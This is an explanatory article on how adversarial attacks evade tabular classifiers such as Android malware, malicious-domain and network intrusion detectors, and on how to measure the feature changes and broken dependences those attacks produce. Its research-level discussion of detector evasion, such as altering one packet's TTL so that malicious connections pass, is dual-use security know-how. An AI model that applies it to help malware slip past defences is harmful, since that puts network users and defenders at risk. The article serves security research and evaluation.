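Finally, increases and decreases need separate frequencies. If an attack raises the HTML share in 30 of 100 pairs and lowers it in another 30, the feature changes in 60 percent of pairs, but its average signed change may be close to zero. Some attacks can change features in only one direction. *Android HIV* (2018) describes an attack that added an average of 3.5 features to each malicious app and evaded Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, 99 percent of the time when the attacker knew Drebin's features and training data. Most of the added features were "restricted" and "suspicious" API calls, which are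 requests to the operating system. Without the direction, a reader would probably assume that the attack had removed these calls.

### Sampling error

A frequency from a small sample is imprecise. If a feature changed in 10 of 50 pairs, its observed frequency is 20 percent, but the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 11 to 33 percent. With p as the observed frequency and z = 1.96, the interval is

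(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95 percent Wilson interval still works when the count is very low or zero, unlike the simplest textbook interval. Registration age changed in one pair of ten, which gives an interval from 2 to 40 percent. If a feature never changed in 50 pairs, the upper end is still 7 percent, so the attack may change it occasionally.

The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Fifty pairs made from five malware programs, with ten versions of each, may contain little more information than five pairs. The interval also leaves out variation from retraining the classifier.

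### How the attack's objective shapes the frequencies

Attacks that define a small change differently will alter different features, even against the same classifier. For example, the linear domain classifier gave the malicious domain a score of +0.6, which an attack has to lower to zero to reach the decision boundary. The table shows the smallest change that does this under each of three norms, in standard deviations, ignoring the dependence between features.

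| Feature | Weight | Smallest L1 | Smallest L2 | Smallest L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | −1.0 | +0.60 | +0.32 | +0.25 |
| Connections | +0.5 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Hosts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connections per host | −0.8 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Share of connections returning HTML | −0.1 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| Features changed | | 1 | 4 | 4 |

L1 measures the total change across features, so the attacker minimizes it by changing only the feature with the largest weight. L2 is larger for one large change than for several small ones with the same total, so the best solution changes each feature in proportion to its weight. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so the attacker can change every other feature by the same amount without increasing it. The HTML share hardly affects the score, but its modification frequency would be 100 percent under L2 and L-infinity and zero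 under L1.

With a linear classifier and no limits on the features, these frequencies would be the same for every malicious domain, but limits make them vary. For example, if a domain already has the maximum number of bytes, an L1 attack has to change connections per host instead. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) also notes that when feature values have bounds, the best features to change generally differ between Android malware samples.

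The number of features an attack changes also depends on its search procedure. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, ran two attacks on the same kind of decision tree, a classifier that sorts websites by a series of yes-or-no tests. The first attack started at the final test that had led to the label "malicious" and changed features until the site reached a benign outcome. It altered 7.23 features on average, and 87.6 percent of the malicious sites evaded detection. The second looked for the complete path to a benign outcome that needed the fewest changes. It altered 6.19 features on average, and 89.1 percent of the sites evaded detection.

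Although the two attacks had similar evasion rates, only the content length and the time taken to fetch the site were among the most frequently changed features in both. The first attack also often changed the length of the web address, the number of embedded addresses and the number of packets sent to the site. The second often changed the number of special characters in the address. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the attacks. They also found that the features the attacks changed were mostly not the ones that a standard feature-selection method ranked as most informative about the class, so how often an attack changes a feature does not measure how well that feature predicts the class.

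The classifier has just as much influence on how often each feature changes. In the 2024 study, He and colleagues ran DeepFool on the same 6,513 census records against three classifiers. The attack changed a person's race in 9.95 percent of pairs against a neural network, 0.3 percent against logistic regression and none against a linear support vector classifier. Marital status changed in 16.8, 7.2 and 0 percent of pairs, respectively. Reporting DeepFool's 10 percent rate for race without naming the network would therefore be misleading.

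### Comparing attacks by features changed and distance

The same study compared five attacks on three classifiers and five datasets. These are the results for the neural network on the census data, which has 12 features, four of them numeric.

| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | L2 distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.7% | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 85.2% | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
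| Carlini–Wagner | 45.2% | 3.09 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | 84.5% | 4.74 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

FGSM changed an average of only 3.69 of 12 features because it changed nearly all the numeric features but none of the categorical ones. On datasets with only numeric features, every attack changed most or nearly all of them, averaging at least 6.8 of 8 in the diabetes records and 29.7 of 30 in the breast cancer data. L0 therefore does little to distinguish the attacks on these datasets. Against logistic regression on the breast cancer data, for example, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool both changed about 30 features, but their L2 distances were 0.44 and 1.70.

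In the table, DeepFool changes an average of 4.74 features per pair. Only four features are numeric, so an average of at least 0.74 of the changed features must be categorical. The modification frequencies of race, sex and marital status add up to 0.32 categorical changes per pair.

Carlini–Wagner has the smallest distances in the table, but it succeeded only about half as often as the other attacks. He and colleagues found that successful examples from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool tended to lie farther from the original than failed ones, so Carlini–Wagner's failures may partly explain its low average.

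*TabAttackBench*, by the same group, extended the comparison in 2025 to 11 datasets and four models: logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers (TabTransformer and FTTransformer). It dropped one attack and added BIM, which works like PGD without the random start. On most of the eight numeric datasets, the three attacks with an L-infinity limit (FGSM, BIM and PGD) changed about 80 to 100 percent of the features. DeepFool typically changed between 17 and 80 percent. Carlini–Wagner changed between zero and 74 percent on most datasets, with only 5 to 28 percent on MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 features.

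Distance and deviation followed a similar pattern. On the census data, Carlini–Wagner's average L2 distance was at most 0.13, and 14 to 34 percent of its altered vectors were statistical outliers. DeepFool's distances were 0.30 to 0.41, with 20 to 46 percent outliers. The three L-infinity attacks mostly had distances of 0.64 to 1.96, and nearly all their vectors were outliers. The breast cancer data was an exception, because every attack changed more than 80 percent of the features and even Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool produced at least 67 percent outliers.

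The comparison is weaker because the DeepFool results disagree and neither paper states the smallest change it counts. DeepFool minimises the L2 distance, so against logistic regression it should change almost every feature with a non-zero weight, as it did in the 2024 study. In the benchmark, however, it changed only 17 to 24 percent of the features on Higgs, the particle-collision dataset. Rounding values before counting the changes might explain the lower figure.

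It is also unclear which limits the attacks used. The paper gives a common L-infinity limit of 0.3 for these comparisons. The speech dataset phoneme has five features, so that limit allows an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, but the paper reports 1.27 for PGD against logistic regression. An appendix lists separate limits for each dataset and model, including 1 for this case and 0.07 for Higgs. If the researchers used those instead, some of the differences between attacks reflect different limits, and the small distances on Higgs may be mainly due to its tighter limit.

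### Do evenly spread weights force more changes?

If a classifier relies heavily on one feature, an attacker may need to change only that one. Zhang and colleagues trace the proposed remedy, spreading the weights more evenly, to Kolcz and Teo (2009) and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010). In a linear classifier, changing feature j can lower the score by at most |w_j| × r_j, where w_j is the feature's weight and r_j is how far the attacker can move the feature in the direction that lowers the score. The attacker starts with the feature that can lower the score most and adds others until the score falls enough to evade the classifier.

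Suppose two spam filters each use ten words with weights that add up to 10, and an email scores 2.5 above the threshold in both. In the first filter, one word has a weight of 5.5 and the other nine have 0.5 each, so the spammer can evade it by changing only the heaviest word. In the second, every word has a weight of 1, so the spammer has to change three.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for weight evenness:

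E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − Σ S_k)

Here d is the number of features, S_k is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights, and the sum runs from k = 1 to d. E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. It is 0.5 for the first filter and 1 for the second.

Researchers have built detectors on this idea. Drebin's linear classifier was easy to evade by adding a handful of features, and *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes a version called Sec-SVM that caps every weight. The Sec-SVM that Pierazzi and colleagues trained was worse at detecting malware than the uncapped classifier, partly because of the cap and partly because their training procedure converged less well.

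The advantage also depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) shows that penalising the largest weight, which evens out the weights, protects best when changes are measured by L1 distance, while the ordinary penalty on the squared weights protects best under L2 distance. In the paper's experiments with spam and PDF malware, where attackers want to change few features, the classifier with the penalty on the largest weight held up best as the number of changes grew.

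But evenness alone did not correctly rank the classifiers by how hard they were to evade. On the PDF data, one classifier with less even weights than a standard support vector machine was harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues explain that the attacker could only add keywords, while their evenness measure covers both additions and removals. A large weight doesn't help the attacker if lowering the score would require removing a keyword.

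Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence against using evenness as a measure of security. They trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost zero correlation between a filter's evenness and the average minimum number of words a spammer had to change. They argue that this is because evenness ignores the data. The arithmetic above supports this, since the number of changes also depends on how far each email is above the threshold and which words it already contains. The correlation could also be low because all 200 filters had similar evenness, so the result does not rule out a benefit from making very uneven weights more even.

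An attacker may need to change only one feature to evade a network intrusion detector. Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (*When Explanations Help Attackers*, 2026) tested a neural network that reads six header fields from each of the first ten packets of a connection. SHAP attributed more than 40 percent of the model's decisions to one field, the time to live (TTL), which limits how many more routers a packet can pass through. Changing only the fourth packet's TTL made 94 of 100 malicious connections pass as benign. Random changes to up to three features, tried one at a time, succeeded for 54 percent.

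The Wilson intervals are about 88 to 97 percent and 44 to 63 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the researchers tested the random changes on a different set of connections, the 100 they had used to calculate the SHAP values. The attack changed only one feature, but it had to raise the fourth packet's TTL well above 128, the value in most benign connections. An L0 of 1 can therefore involve a large and conspicuous change.

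This result fits the evenness argument's warning, since a model that depended heavily on one field failed when that field changed. It does not test the remedy, because the researchers did not train a second network that relied on its features more evenly. The network is also non-linear, so it has no single weight per feature, and SHAP values are not a substitute for weights. Random changes to TCP flags, a field with little SHAP importance, often worked too. But each input position received only about five random tries on average, so a 100 percent success rate at one position is weak evidence.

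The modification frequencies in this experiment depend heavily on the order of the search, because the attack tried the features with the highest SHAP importance first and stopped as soon as one worked. On the 100 new connections, the fourth packet's TTL has a frequency of 94 percent and every other feature has a frequency of zero. In the earlier set, however, changing another header field, the TCP window size, in the second, fourth or sixth packet also evaded the detector every time the guided attack tried it.

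## Kinds of feature dependence and how to test whether a change respects them

Modification frequencies treat each feature separately, so they cannot show that two features changed together because one follows from the other. Features can depend on one another in four ways, and the kind of dependence a change breaks determines whether the resulting input is impossible or only odd.

| Kind of dependence | General form | Example | If a change breaks it |
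|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | x_j = h(other features) | Connections per host = connections / hosts | No object has these features |
| Logical rule | g(x) ≤ b | Hosts ≤ connections | No object has these features |
| Statistical association | The average of x_j varies with x_k | Domains with more connections tend to have more bytes | The object is unusual |
| Causal influence | x_j = f_j(causes of x_j, noise) | Opening connections adds bytes | An effect is missing, or appears without its cause |

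### Exact arithmetic and logical rules

A feature depends on others by exact arithmetic when software calculates it from them. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person of 70 kg and 1.75 m has an index of 22.9. If an attack lowers the weight to 63 kg, the index has to fall to 20.6, because a record with the new weight, the same height and the old index is impossible.

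An exact formula restricts the values features can take together, but it does not determine which of them the attacker changed. For example, 20 connections and two hosts give 10 connections per host. That ratio rises to 20 if the attacker either increases the connections to 40 or reduces the hosts to one.

Logical rules limit which values can occur, alone or together. A range is the simplest case: the share of connections returning HTML must lie between 0 and 1. In a one-hot code, each column c_k must be 0 or 1, and the columns for one category must add up to 1. If-then rules link different features. For example, if a connection uses UDP, a protocol that has no resets, then its state cannot be "reset". With one-hot columns, this rule becomes

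c_UDP + c_reset ≤ 1.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) expresses all its rules as g(x) ≤ b, where g calculates one or more quantities from the features and b contains their limits. Examples include x_i + x_j ≤ 0 and x_i / x_j ≤ x_k. An exact formula can also be written this way, as two inequalities that together force its two sides to be equal.

The form of a rule affects which attacks can satisfy it. Nishad and colleagues mainly study universal attacks, which add the same vector of changes to many inputs. Such an attack can easily preserve a sum, because adding 100 to both the bytes sent and the total bytes keeps the total correct for every domain. A ratio is harder to preserve, because 20 more connections raise connections per host by 10 for a domain with two hosts but by 4 for a domain with five.

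### Association and causal influence

The usual measure of statistical association is the correlation ρ. With z for a standardised value (the feature minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation),

ρ = average of z_j × z_k over the reference objects.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures only straight-line relations. It is also symmetric, so an analyst cannot use it to tell which feature would change if the other were changed. Suppose connections and bytes have a correlation of 0.9. Domains with one standard deviation more connections then have 0.9 standard deviations more bytes on average, and the same holds with the two features swapped. The effects of an attacker's changes are not symmetric, because opening more connections adds bytes, while requesting larger pages adds bytes without adding connections.

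Two features can even have a strong correlation when neither affects the other. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, built a synthetic dataset in which x₁ is a random number between −1 and 1 and two other features follow from it:

x₂ = 3x₁ + noise
x₃ = e^x₁ + noise

The noise is small, so the correlation between x₂ and x₃ is above 0.95. Raising x₁ would change both, but raising x₂ would not change x₃.

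A causal equation includes the direction that correlation lacks. It calculates x_j from the features that directly influence it, plus noise, so a change in one of these causes carries over to x_j, but a change in x_j does not carry back. Zhou and colleagues give the example of income and tax bracket. Earning more can move a person into a higher bracket, but writing a higher bracket on a form does not raise anyone's income. (The kinds of dependence can overlap. Where the bracket depends only on income, the relation is exact as well as causal.)

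Data alone often cannot show which of two features causes the other. If the features are normally distributed and linearly related, a model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as the reverse. The analyst then needs other knowledge, such as how the malware produces traffic.

### Counting broken rules

For exact formulas and logical rules, the natural test is a count:

violation rate = (pairs in which x′ breaks at least one rule) / (all pairs).

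The analyst should also count how many of the original vectors x break each rule. If many do, the fault is in the rule or the data rather than the attack.

Checks of exact formulas need a tolerance for rounding. A logging tool that keeps two decimals records 20 connections from 3 hosts as 6.67 per host, which differs from 20/3 by 0.0033. A tolerance of 0.005, half a unit in the last stored decimal place, accepts this value. Rounded inputs also cause error. With height rounded to the centimetre and weight to the kilogram, a body mass index of 22.9 can be off by about 0.3. Serious violations are usually far larger. In the impossible domain that Chernikova and Oprea found, connections per host differed from the correct value by more than 170.

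The violation rate depends on how many rules the analyst checks, because breaking one rule is enough to count as a violation. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports two further measures: the share of rules that at least one record breaks, and the average share of rules that each record breaks. If there are 100 pairs and 10 rules, and every pair breaks the same rule, the violation rate is 100 percent and the other two measures are 10 percent. If instead one pair breaks all ten rules and the rest break none, the violation rate is 1 percent, the share of rules broken is 100 percent and the average share is 1 percent. The names of these measures can mislead. One study calls the violation rate the "feasibility rate", according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), so a high value there is bad.

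An attack's success rate can include rule compliance. Nishad and colleagues count a success only if the altered vector satisfies every rule and the classifier mislabels it. By this measure, their universal attack beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Enforcing even the simplest rules can greatly change results. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a network traffic classifier that used two numeric features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. One of their attacks, HopSkipJump, comes from image research and needs only the classifier's answers to queries. Without constraints, it put values of up to 247,739 into one-hot columns that can only contain 0 or 1, and it changed the label of 81.8 percent of 1,000 records. The constrained version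 rounded whole-number features after the attack and set the largest column of each categorical feature to 1 and the others to 0. The share of changed labels fell to 42.9 percent.

Silva and colleagues also propose a discount for attacks that move records too far, which reduced the 81.8 percent to 0.12 percent. The unconstrained attack had a distance of 147.22 against a threshold of 4.03, and for such a large excess the formula multiplies the whole rate by about 1/700. The 0.12 percent is therefore not the share of records that were valid.

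The threshold is twice the number of categorical features plus the medians of the scaled numeric ones. Each switch of category changes two columns, so the threshold leaves room for an attack to switch both the protocol and the state. The checks also test each feature separately. A UDP record with the state "reset" would pass, because each category is valid by itself. Silva and colleagues suggest constraints on dependences between features as future work.

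Respecting the data's structure does not have to make an attack weaker. In the same experiment, the A2PM attack changed 89.2 percent of the labels, more than the unconstrained HopSkipJump. As Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it, A2PM keeps numeric changes within intervals based on the data and switches between category combinations it has stored as valid.

### Comparing a feature with its predicted value

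Many relations have no known formula. An analyst can instead train a model on unaltered objects to predict one feature from the others, and then calculate the gap

r_j = x_j − p_j(other features),

where p_j is the model's prediction. Dividing r_j by the standard deviation of the gaps for unaltered objects shows whether it is unusually large. These objects should not be the ones used for training, because a model usually predicts its own training data too well. The analyst should also calculate the gap for both x and x′, since some objects were unusual before the attack.

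Suppose again that connections and bytes have a correlation of 0.9, and that a domain starts at the average for both. If an attack raises both by one standard deviation, the gap is 0.1, because the model predicts a rise of 0.9 in bytes. If the attack raises connections by one standard deviation and lowers bytes by one, the gap is −1.9. The gaps for unaltered domains have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44, so the first gap is 0.2 of these standard deviations and the second is 4.4.

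Itzhakev and colleagues used such predictions to make attacks more consistent. For each dependent feature, they trained a regression model on unaltered records, and during the attack they replaced the feature's value with the model's prediction. The method is meant for features whose formula the attacker does not know or cannot apply because some of its inputs are missing from the data. They judged that only one of their three datasets, which contains records of intensive care patients, needed the method. They applied it to four features: two components of a clinical score, and the highest and lowest invasive readings of mean blood pressure.

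The method assumes that the dependent features do not depend on one another, which is doubtful for the two blood pressure readings. Separate regressions could predict a maximum below the minimum, so an analyst would still have to check for this. Before training, the researchers had also reduced each group of features with correlations above 0.9 to a single feature, which removed many of the strongest dependences from the experiment.

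Itzhakev and colleagues tested the altered records with two anomaly detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. An autoencoder flags records that it reconstructs unusually badly. They trained a separate detector for each class and compared every altered record with the class the classifier had assigned to it. They argue that a small change can look ordinary in the whole dataset but odd for the record's new class.

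On the intensive care data, the detectors flagged 3 to 4 percent of unaltered records. The isolation forest flagged 95 to 97 percent of the successful records from the boundary attack, which starts with a large change and gradually reduces it, but about 20 to 30 percent of those from HopSkipJump. For attacks prepared on a substitute model, the rate was 50 to 65 percent when the researchers chose features at random and below 30 percent when they chose important ones. All these attacks included the regression step, so the differences between them do not show how much that step helped.

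Zhou and colleagues went further and tried to learn the causal equations. They trained several neural networks to identify which features influence which, and designed an attack, LCSA, that follows each change to a feature by updating the features that depend on it. To score how badly a change breaks the dependence, they square the gap between each numeric feature and its predicted value, divide by twice the variance of that feature's gaps in the original data, and add up the results. For each categorical feature, they add a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the chosen category.

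On synthetic data, the researchers knew the true equations, so they could measure the average gap directly. In a dataset where each feature influences the next, LCSA reduced the classifier's accuracy to 13.9 percent with an average gap of 0.14. CAPGD, a gradient attack, reduced accuracy further, to 8.3 percent, but with a gap of 1.59. LCSA's small gap depends on the learned model being roughly right. When the researchers reversed causal directions in the model for the dataset with x₁ as a common cause, the gap rose as high as 9.2, but accuracy under attack stayed below 35 percent. An attack's success rate is therefore no evidence that its model of the dependences is right.

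The true equations relating features are unknown for real datasets, so Zhou and colleagues also used an isolation forest, which detects anomalies. It flagged between 10 and 53 percent of LCSA's successful records as anomalous, depending on the dataset, and on every dataset it flagged a higher percentage for each of the six other attacks. This suggests that LCSA's changes fit the data better, but a record that the detector doesn't flag can still break an exact rule.

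### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how well a change fits the correlations between all the features at once. For a vector of changes d, its square is

D² = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference objects, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

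D² = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.9, two changes of the same ordinary length can have very different Mahalanobis distances.

| Change | Ordinary length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1 − 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20 |

The change (1, 1) moves both features the way they usually vary together, while (1, −1) moves them in opposite directions. The result agrees with the prediction gaps because D² is the square of the first feature's change plus the square of the scaled gap in the second, which gives 1 + 0.05 for (1, 1) and 1 + 19 for (1, −1).

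If both features are bell-shaped and the object starts at their average, about 59 percent of reference objects lie at least as far out as the end point of the change (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 lies as far out as the end point of (1, −1).

A change can fit the correlations badly without making the object more unusual, depending on where the object starts. For example, the change (1, −1) moves an object from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5). The change has a squared distance of 20, but the object's squared distance from the average is 5 both before and after. An explanation should therefore give the distance of the change and the object's distance from the average before and after it. The outlier rates in *TabAttackBench* are based only on the object's position after the attack.

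Σ has no inverse if one feature is always the sum of two others, or if all the columns of a one-hot code are present. Many programs then use the pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores any direction in which the reference data never vary. The part of a change that breaks the sum then adds nothing to the distance, even though it makes the vector impossible. Analysts should check exact rules separately and leave out one of the features involved before calculating the distance.

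The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is, which may help to predict whether a detector would notice it, but it does not show whether the change is possible. Raising connections per host alone, even from 10 to 10.5, breaks the formula although the distance is short. An attacker who only requests larger pages can move bytes far from their usual relation to connections, and the resulting traffic is real.

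### How often attacks take dependence into account

In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 considered in some way whether the altered inputs were feasible. The most common precaution was keeping each feature within its valid type and range, which 38 studies did. Features that an attacker cannot change were protected in 33 studies, and 28 considered relations between features. Only 13 studies did all three.

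Among the 28, Dyrmishi and colleagues count 19 that enforced the relations explicitly and 13 that relied on them implicitly, so some did both. Implicit methods usually train a generative model to imitate the data, in the hope that its output will follow the same relations. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that this often fails, citing Stoian and colleagues' finding that up to 99 percent of generated samples break constraints.

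That figure refers to synthetic data generation, not evasion attacks. In their 2024 study, Stoian and colleagues trained five generative models to produce records from scratch and counted the records that broke at least one rule. Each dataset had between 4 and 31 rules. On intensive care data, two of the models had violation rates of 99.9 percent. On loan data, one model, WGAN, reached 100 percent, while the other four had rates between 3.9 and 13.1 percent. On a phishing dataset, all five models had rates between 3.0 and 11.1 percent.

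*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) found equally high rates on a housing dataset, where every record generated by WGAN and a second model broke at least one rule. But on the loan data, WGAN's rate was 47.5 percent, less than half its 2024 rate. Differences in the rules or in training could explain the gap. The two studies show that generative models do not reliably learn the rules of a dataset. They do not show how many adversarial pairs are impossible, because an attack starts from a real record and may change only a few of its features.

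Stoian and colleagues solved the problem for their generative models by adding a repair step. It goes through the features in a fixed order and moves each one by the smallest amount that satisfies the rules, given the features already processed. For example, if the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5, and the margin for a strict inequality is 0.1, the record (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1). The repair step reduced the violation rate to zero for every model and dataset, which is guaranteed for rules of this kind. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that recent attacks combine generative models with similar repairs.

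A repair makes the attack harder to explain because it adds changes that the search did not choose. The order of the features also affects which ones the repair changes. For example, if a record's maximum haemoglobin is below its minimum, either raising the maximum or lowering the minimum could satisfy the rule. An explanation should therefore compare the vectors before and after the repair and list the features that only the repair changed.

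### Written rules and mined rules

Experts wrote the rules by hand in 14 of the reviewed studies. A handwritten rule usually comes with a reason, for example that a patient's maximum reading cannot be below the minimum. But writing rules takes time, and experts have to start again for each new dataset.

Five studies extracted rules from data automatically, and one of these combined mining with manual inspection. CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that must never all hold at once. For example, "hosts equal 1" and "connections per host differs from connections" must never both be true. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, CaFA finds these constraints with a mining program called FastADC, then uses a solver for logical formulas to move the altered vector to values that satisfy them. Nishad and colleagues also propose a procedure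 for learning constraints from data when nobody has specified them.

Mining can produce rules that hold in the data only by accident. Suppose that none of the 1,000 domains in a log is both less than a month old and in contact with more than three hosts. A mining program could turn this into a rule, although nothing prevents a fourth host from contacting a new domain. If the 1,000 domains were sampled independently, the 95 percent upper limit for the true share of exceptions is still about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 in a million domains. Mining also tests so many candidate rules that some will hold by chance. The 89 features of Chernikova and Oprea's domain classifier form 3,916 pairs, and each pair allows many possible rules. An accidental rule makes an attack look weaker than it is, because the analyst rejects altered inputs that could occur.

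Incomplete rules let impossible vectors pass the test and count as successes. This would happen, for example, if no rule related connections per host to the other features. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of rule mining, because it keeps only a small set of high-confidence rules and misses most of the relations between features. Yadav and colleagues, who used CaFA in their 2026 comparison of classifiers, describe it as ensuring valid inputs, but CaFA ensures only that inputs satisfy the rules it has mined.

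An attack that repairs its output to satisfy a set of rules will have a violation rate of zero on those rules, even if the rules are poor, so a meaningful test needs rules from another source. Analysts can also check mined rules against new data, which should expose many that held only by chance, and ask an expert to review the rest.

When software calculates the features, its code is often the best source of information about how they depend on each other. If the code divides connections by hosts, that formula holds for every domain, including those absent from the logs. An analyst still has to use data to estimate associations that aren't in the code, such as the one between connections and bytes.

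## Direct and indirect changes: tracing several feature changes to one action

A feature change is direct if the attacker set out to alter that feature, and indirect if it follows from an action aimed at something else, usually because features depend on one another. In the domain example, opening 20 more connections changed four features: bytes, connections, connections per host and the HTML share. Both "four features modified" and "one action" describe this correctly, because a single action can change any number of features.

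To put this exactly, let a be an action and a(z) the object after it. The action's effect on the features is

e(a) = φ(a(z)) − φ(z),

where φ is the feature mapping. If the attacker aimed to alter a set of features T, the non-zero entries of e(a) for features in T are direct changes, and the other non-zero entries are indirect changes.

The same change can therefore be direct or indirect, depending on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wanted more of the traffic to look like web browsing, the change in the HTML share is direct and the other three are indirect. If the attacker wanted to raise connections per host, that change is direct instead. All four changes belong to the same action either way, so an analyst who doesn't know the aim can still assign changes to actions.

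For a simulated attack, you can usually tell from the search log which change the attack was trying to make. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), an evaluation of network intrusion detectors, one attack tries a small step up or down in a single feature, keeps the step if it lowers the attack score, and moves on to the next feature. Attacks that let every feature change freely, such as the one by Nassiri and colleagues, produce only direct changes because the search sets every value itself.

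### Applying one action at a time

An analyst who has the original object and can repeat the attacker's actions can trace the changes as follows:

1. List the actions.
2. Apply each action alone to a fresh copy of the original object.
3. Recompute all the features, including those that nobody expects to change.
4. Record which features moved, in which direction and by how much.
5. Apply all the actions together and check that the result matches x′.

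If the last step gives a different vector, the list of actions is incomplete or the analyst has not reproduced one of them correctly.

The copies must be of the original object because the same action can affect different objects differently. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that adding the same code to two programs can have different side effects. For example, if the new code needs a permission that an app already has, the permission feature does not change.

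Network traffic is harder to trace because the attacker acts while a connection is still running. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker alters packets while sending them, and so has to predict the connection's final features. An analyst with a recording knows those features, but can't tell from it how the server would have replied to different packets.

Two attacks on Android malware detectors use versions of this procedure to plan their changes. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted each piece of benign code into a minimal app and recorded which features appeared, leaving out the three the minimal app already had. When they chose code for a malicious app, they counted only the features that app lacked.

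Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, store the effects in a matrix E with one row per feature and one column per action. An entry is +1 if the action adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. If t is a list of zeros and ones showing which actions the attacker used, the altered vector is

x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π corrects values that a feature cannot take. Each column of E is thus the result of tracing one action. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that nobody can generally compute side effects exactly in advance. For Drebin, whose features record whether an app contains particular components such as permissions and web addresses, Scano and colleagues filled in the matrix by matching strings. Drebin is a favourable case, since a feature that is an average or a maximum would need more than matching.

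Predicted effects can also be incomplete. Scano and colleagues say that Pierazzi and colleagues' estimates missed features added by other code that the copied code needed. In one example, code was copied into an app to add a single web address, but this also added a class for telephone functions and a call that the attack did not need. An analyst has to compute the features from the finished app to be sure of finding such changes.

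### When actions interact

The combined effect of several actions is not always the sum of their separate effects. In the domain example, the attacker could also stop the malware on one of the two machines and have the other make all the connections.

| Feature | Original | More connections only | One host only | Both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 10,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Connections | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
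| Hosts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections per host | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of connections returning HTML | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Each action alone raises connections per host by 10, but together they raise it by 30. The interaction is the part that the separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = both − (more connections only) − (one host only) + original = 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 10.

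Applying the actions one after the other does not show this. If the new connections come first, they seem to account for 10 and the change of hosts for 20, and in the reverse order the two figures are swapped. Removing each action separately from the final object gives an effect of 20 for each, or 40 in total, although the ratio rose by only 30. It is clearer to report the two separate effects and list the interaction as a third item.

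The effects of two actions on a feature can also cancel out. If the attacker had instead infected two more machines and spread the connections over all four, the ratio would have stayed at 40 / 4 = 10. Adding connections alone would raise it to 20, and adding hosts alone would lower it to 5. Both actions therefore affect the feature, even though the vector d shows it as unchanged.

When features can only be 0 or 1, actions can overlap. Scano and colleagues give the example of two actions that each add the same feature. The effects sum to 2, and Π reduces the result to 1. Removing either action alone would leave the feature at 1, so someone who tested the actions by removing one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

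Some actions work only in a particular order. Scano and colleagues hide calls to Android functions by routing them through a wrapper and then looking up the function by name while the app runs. The wrapper must be added first, because the reverse order can crash the app. When order matters, the analyst should follow the attacker's order and recompute the features after every action.

Ten actions have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test if each one requires rebuilding a program. A practical compromise is to test each action alone, each of the 45 pairs, and the full set. If the separate effects and the pairwise interactions add up to d, interactions among three or more actions probably do not matter.

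### When only the feature vectors are available

An analyst who doesn't have the object can use exact formulas to find which feature changes follow necessarily from others. In the domain example, the number of connections per host doubled because the number of connections changed, which leaves three changes to explain: bytes, connections and HTML share.

No formula reduces these three to one. The vectors do show that the number of HTML connections rose from 0.10 × 20 = 2 to 0.50 × 40 = 20. If the attacker could only add connections, then 18 of the 20 new ones returned HTML. But if the attacker could also stop existing connections, the malware could have produced the same two vectors by dropping ten connections that returned other content and opening 30 new ones, 18 of them with HTML.

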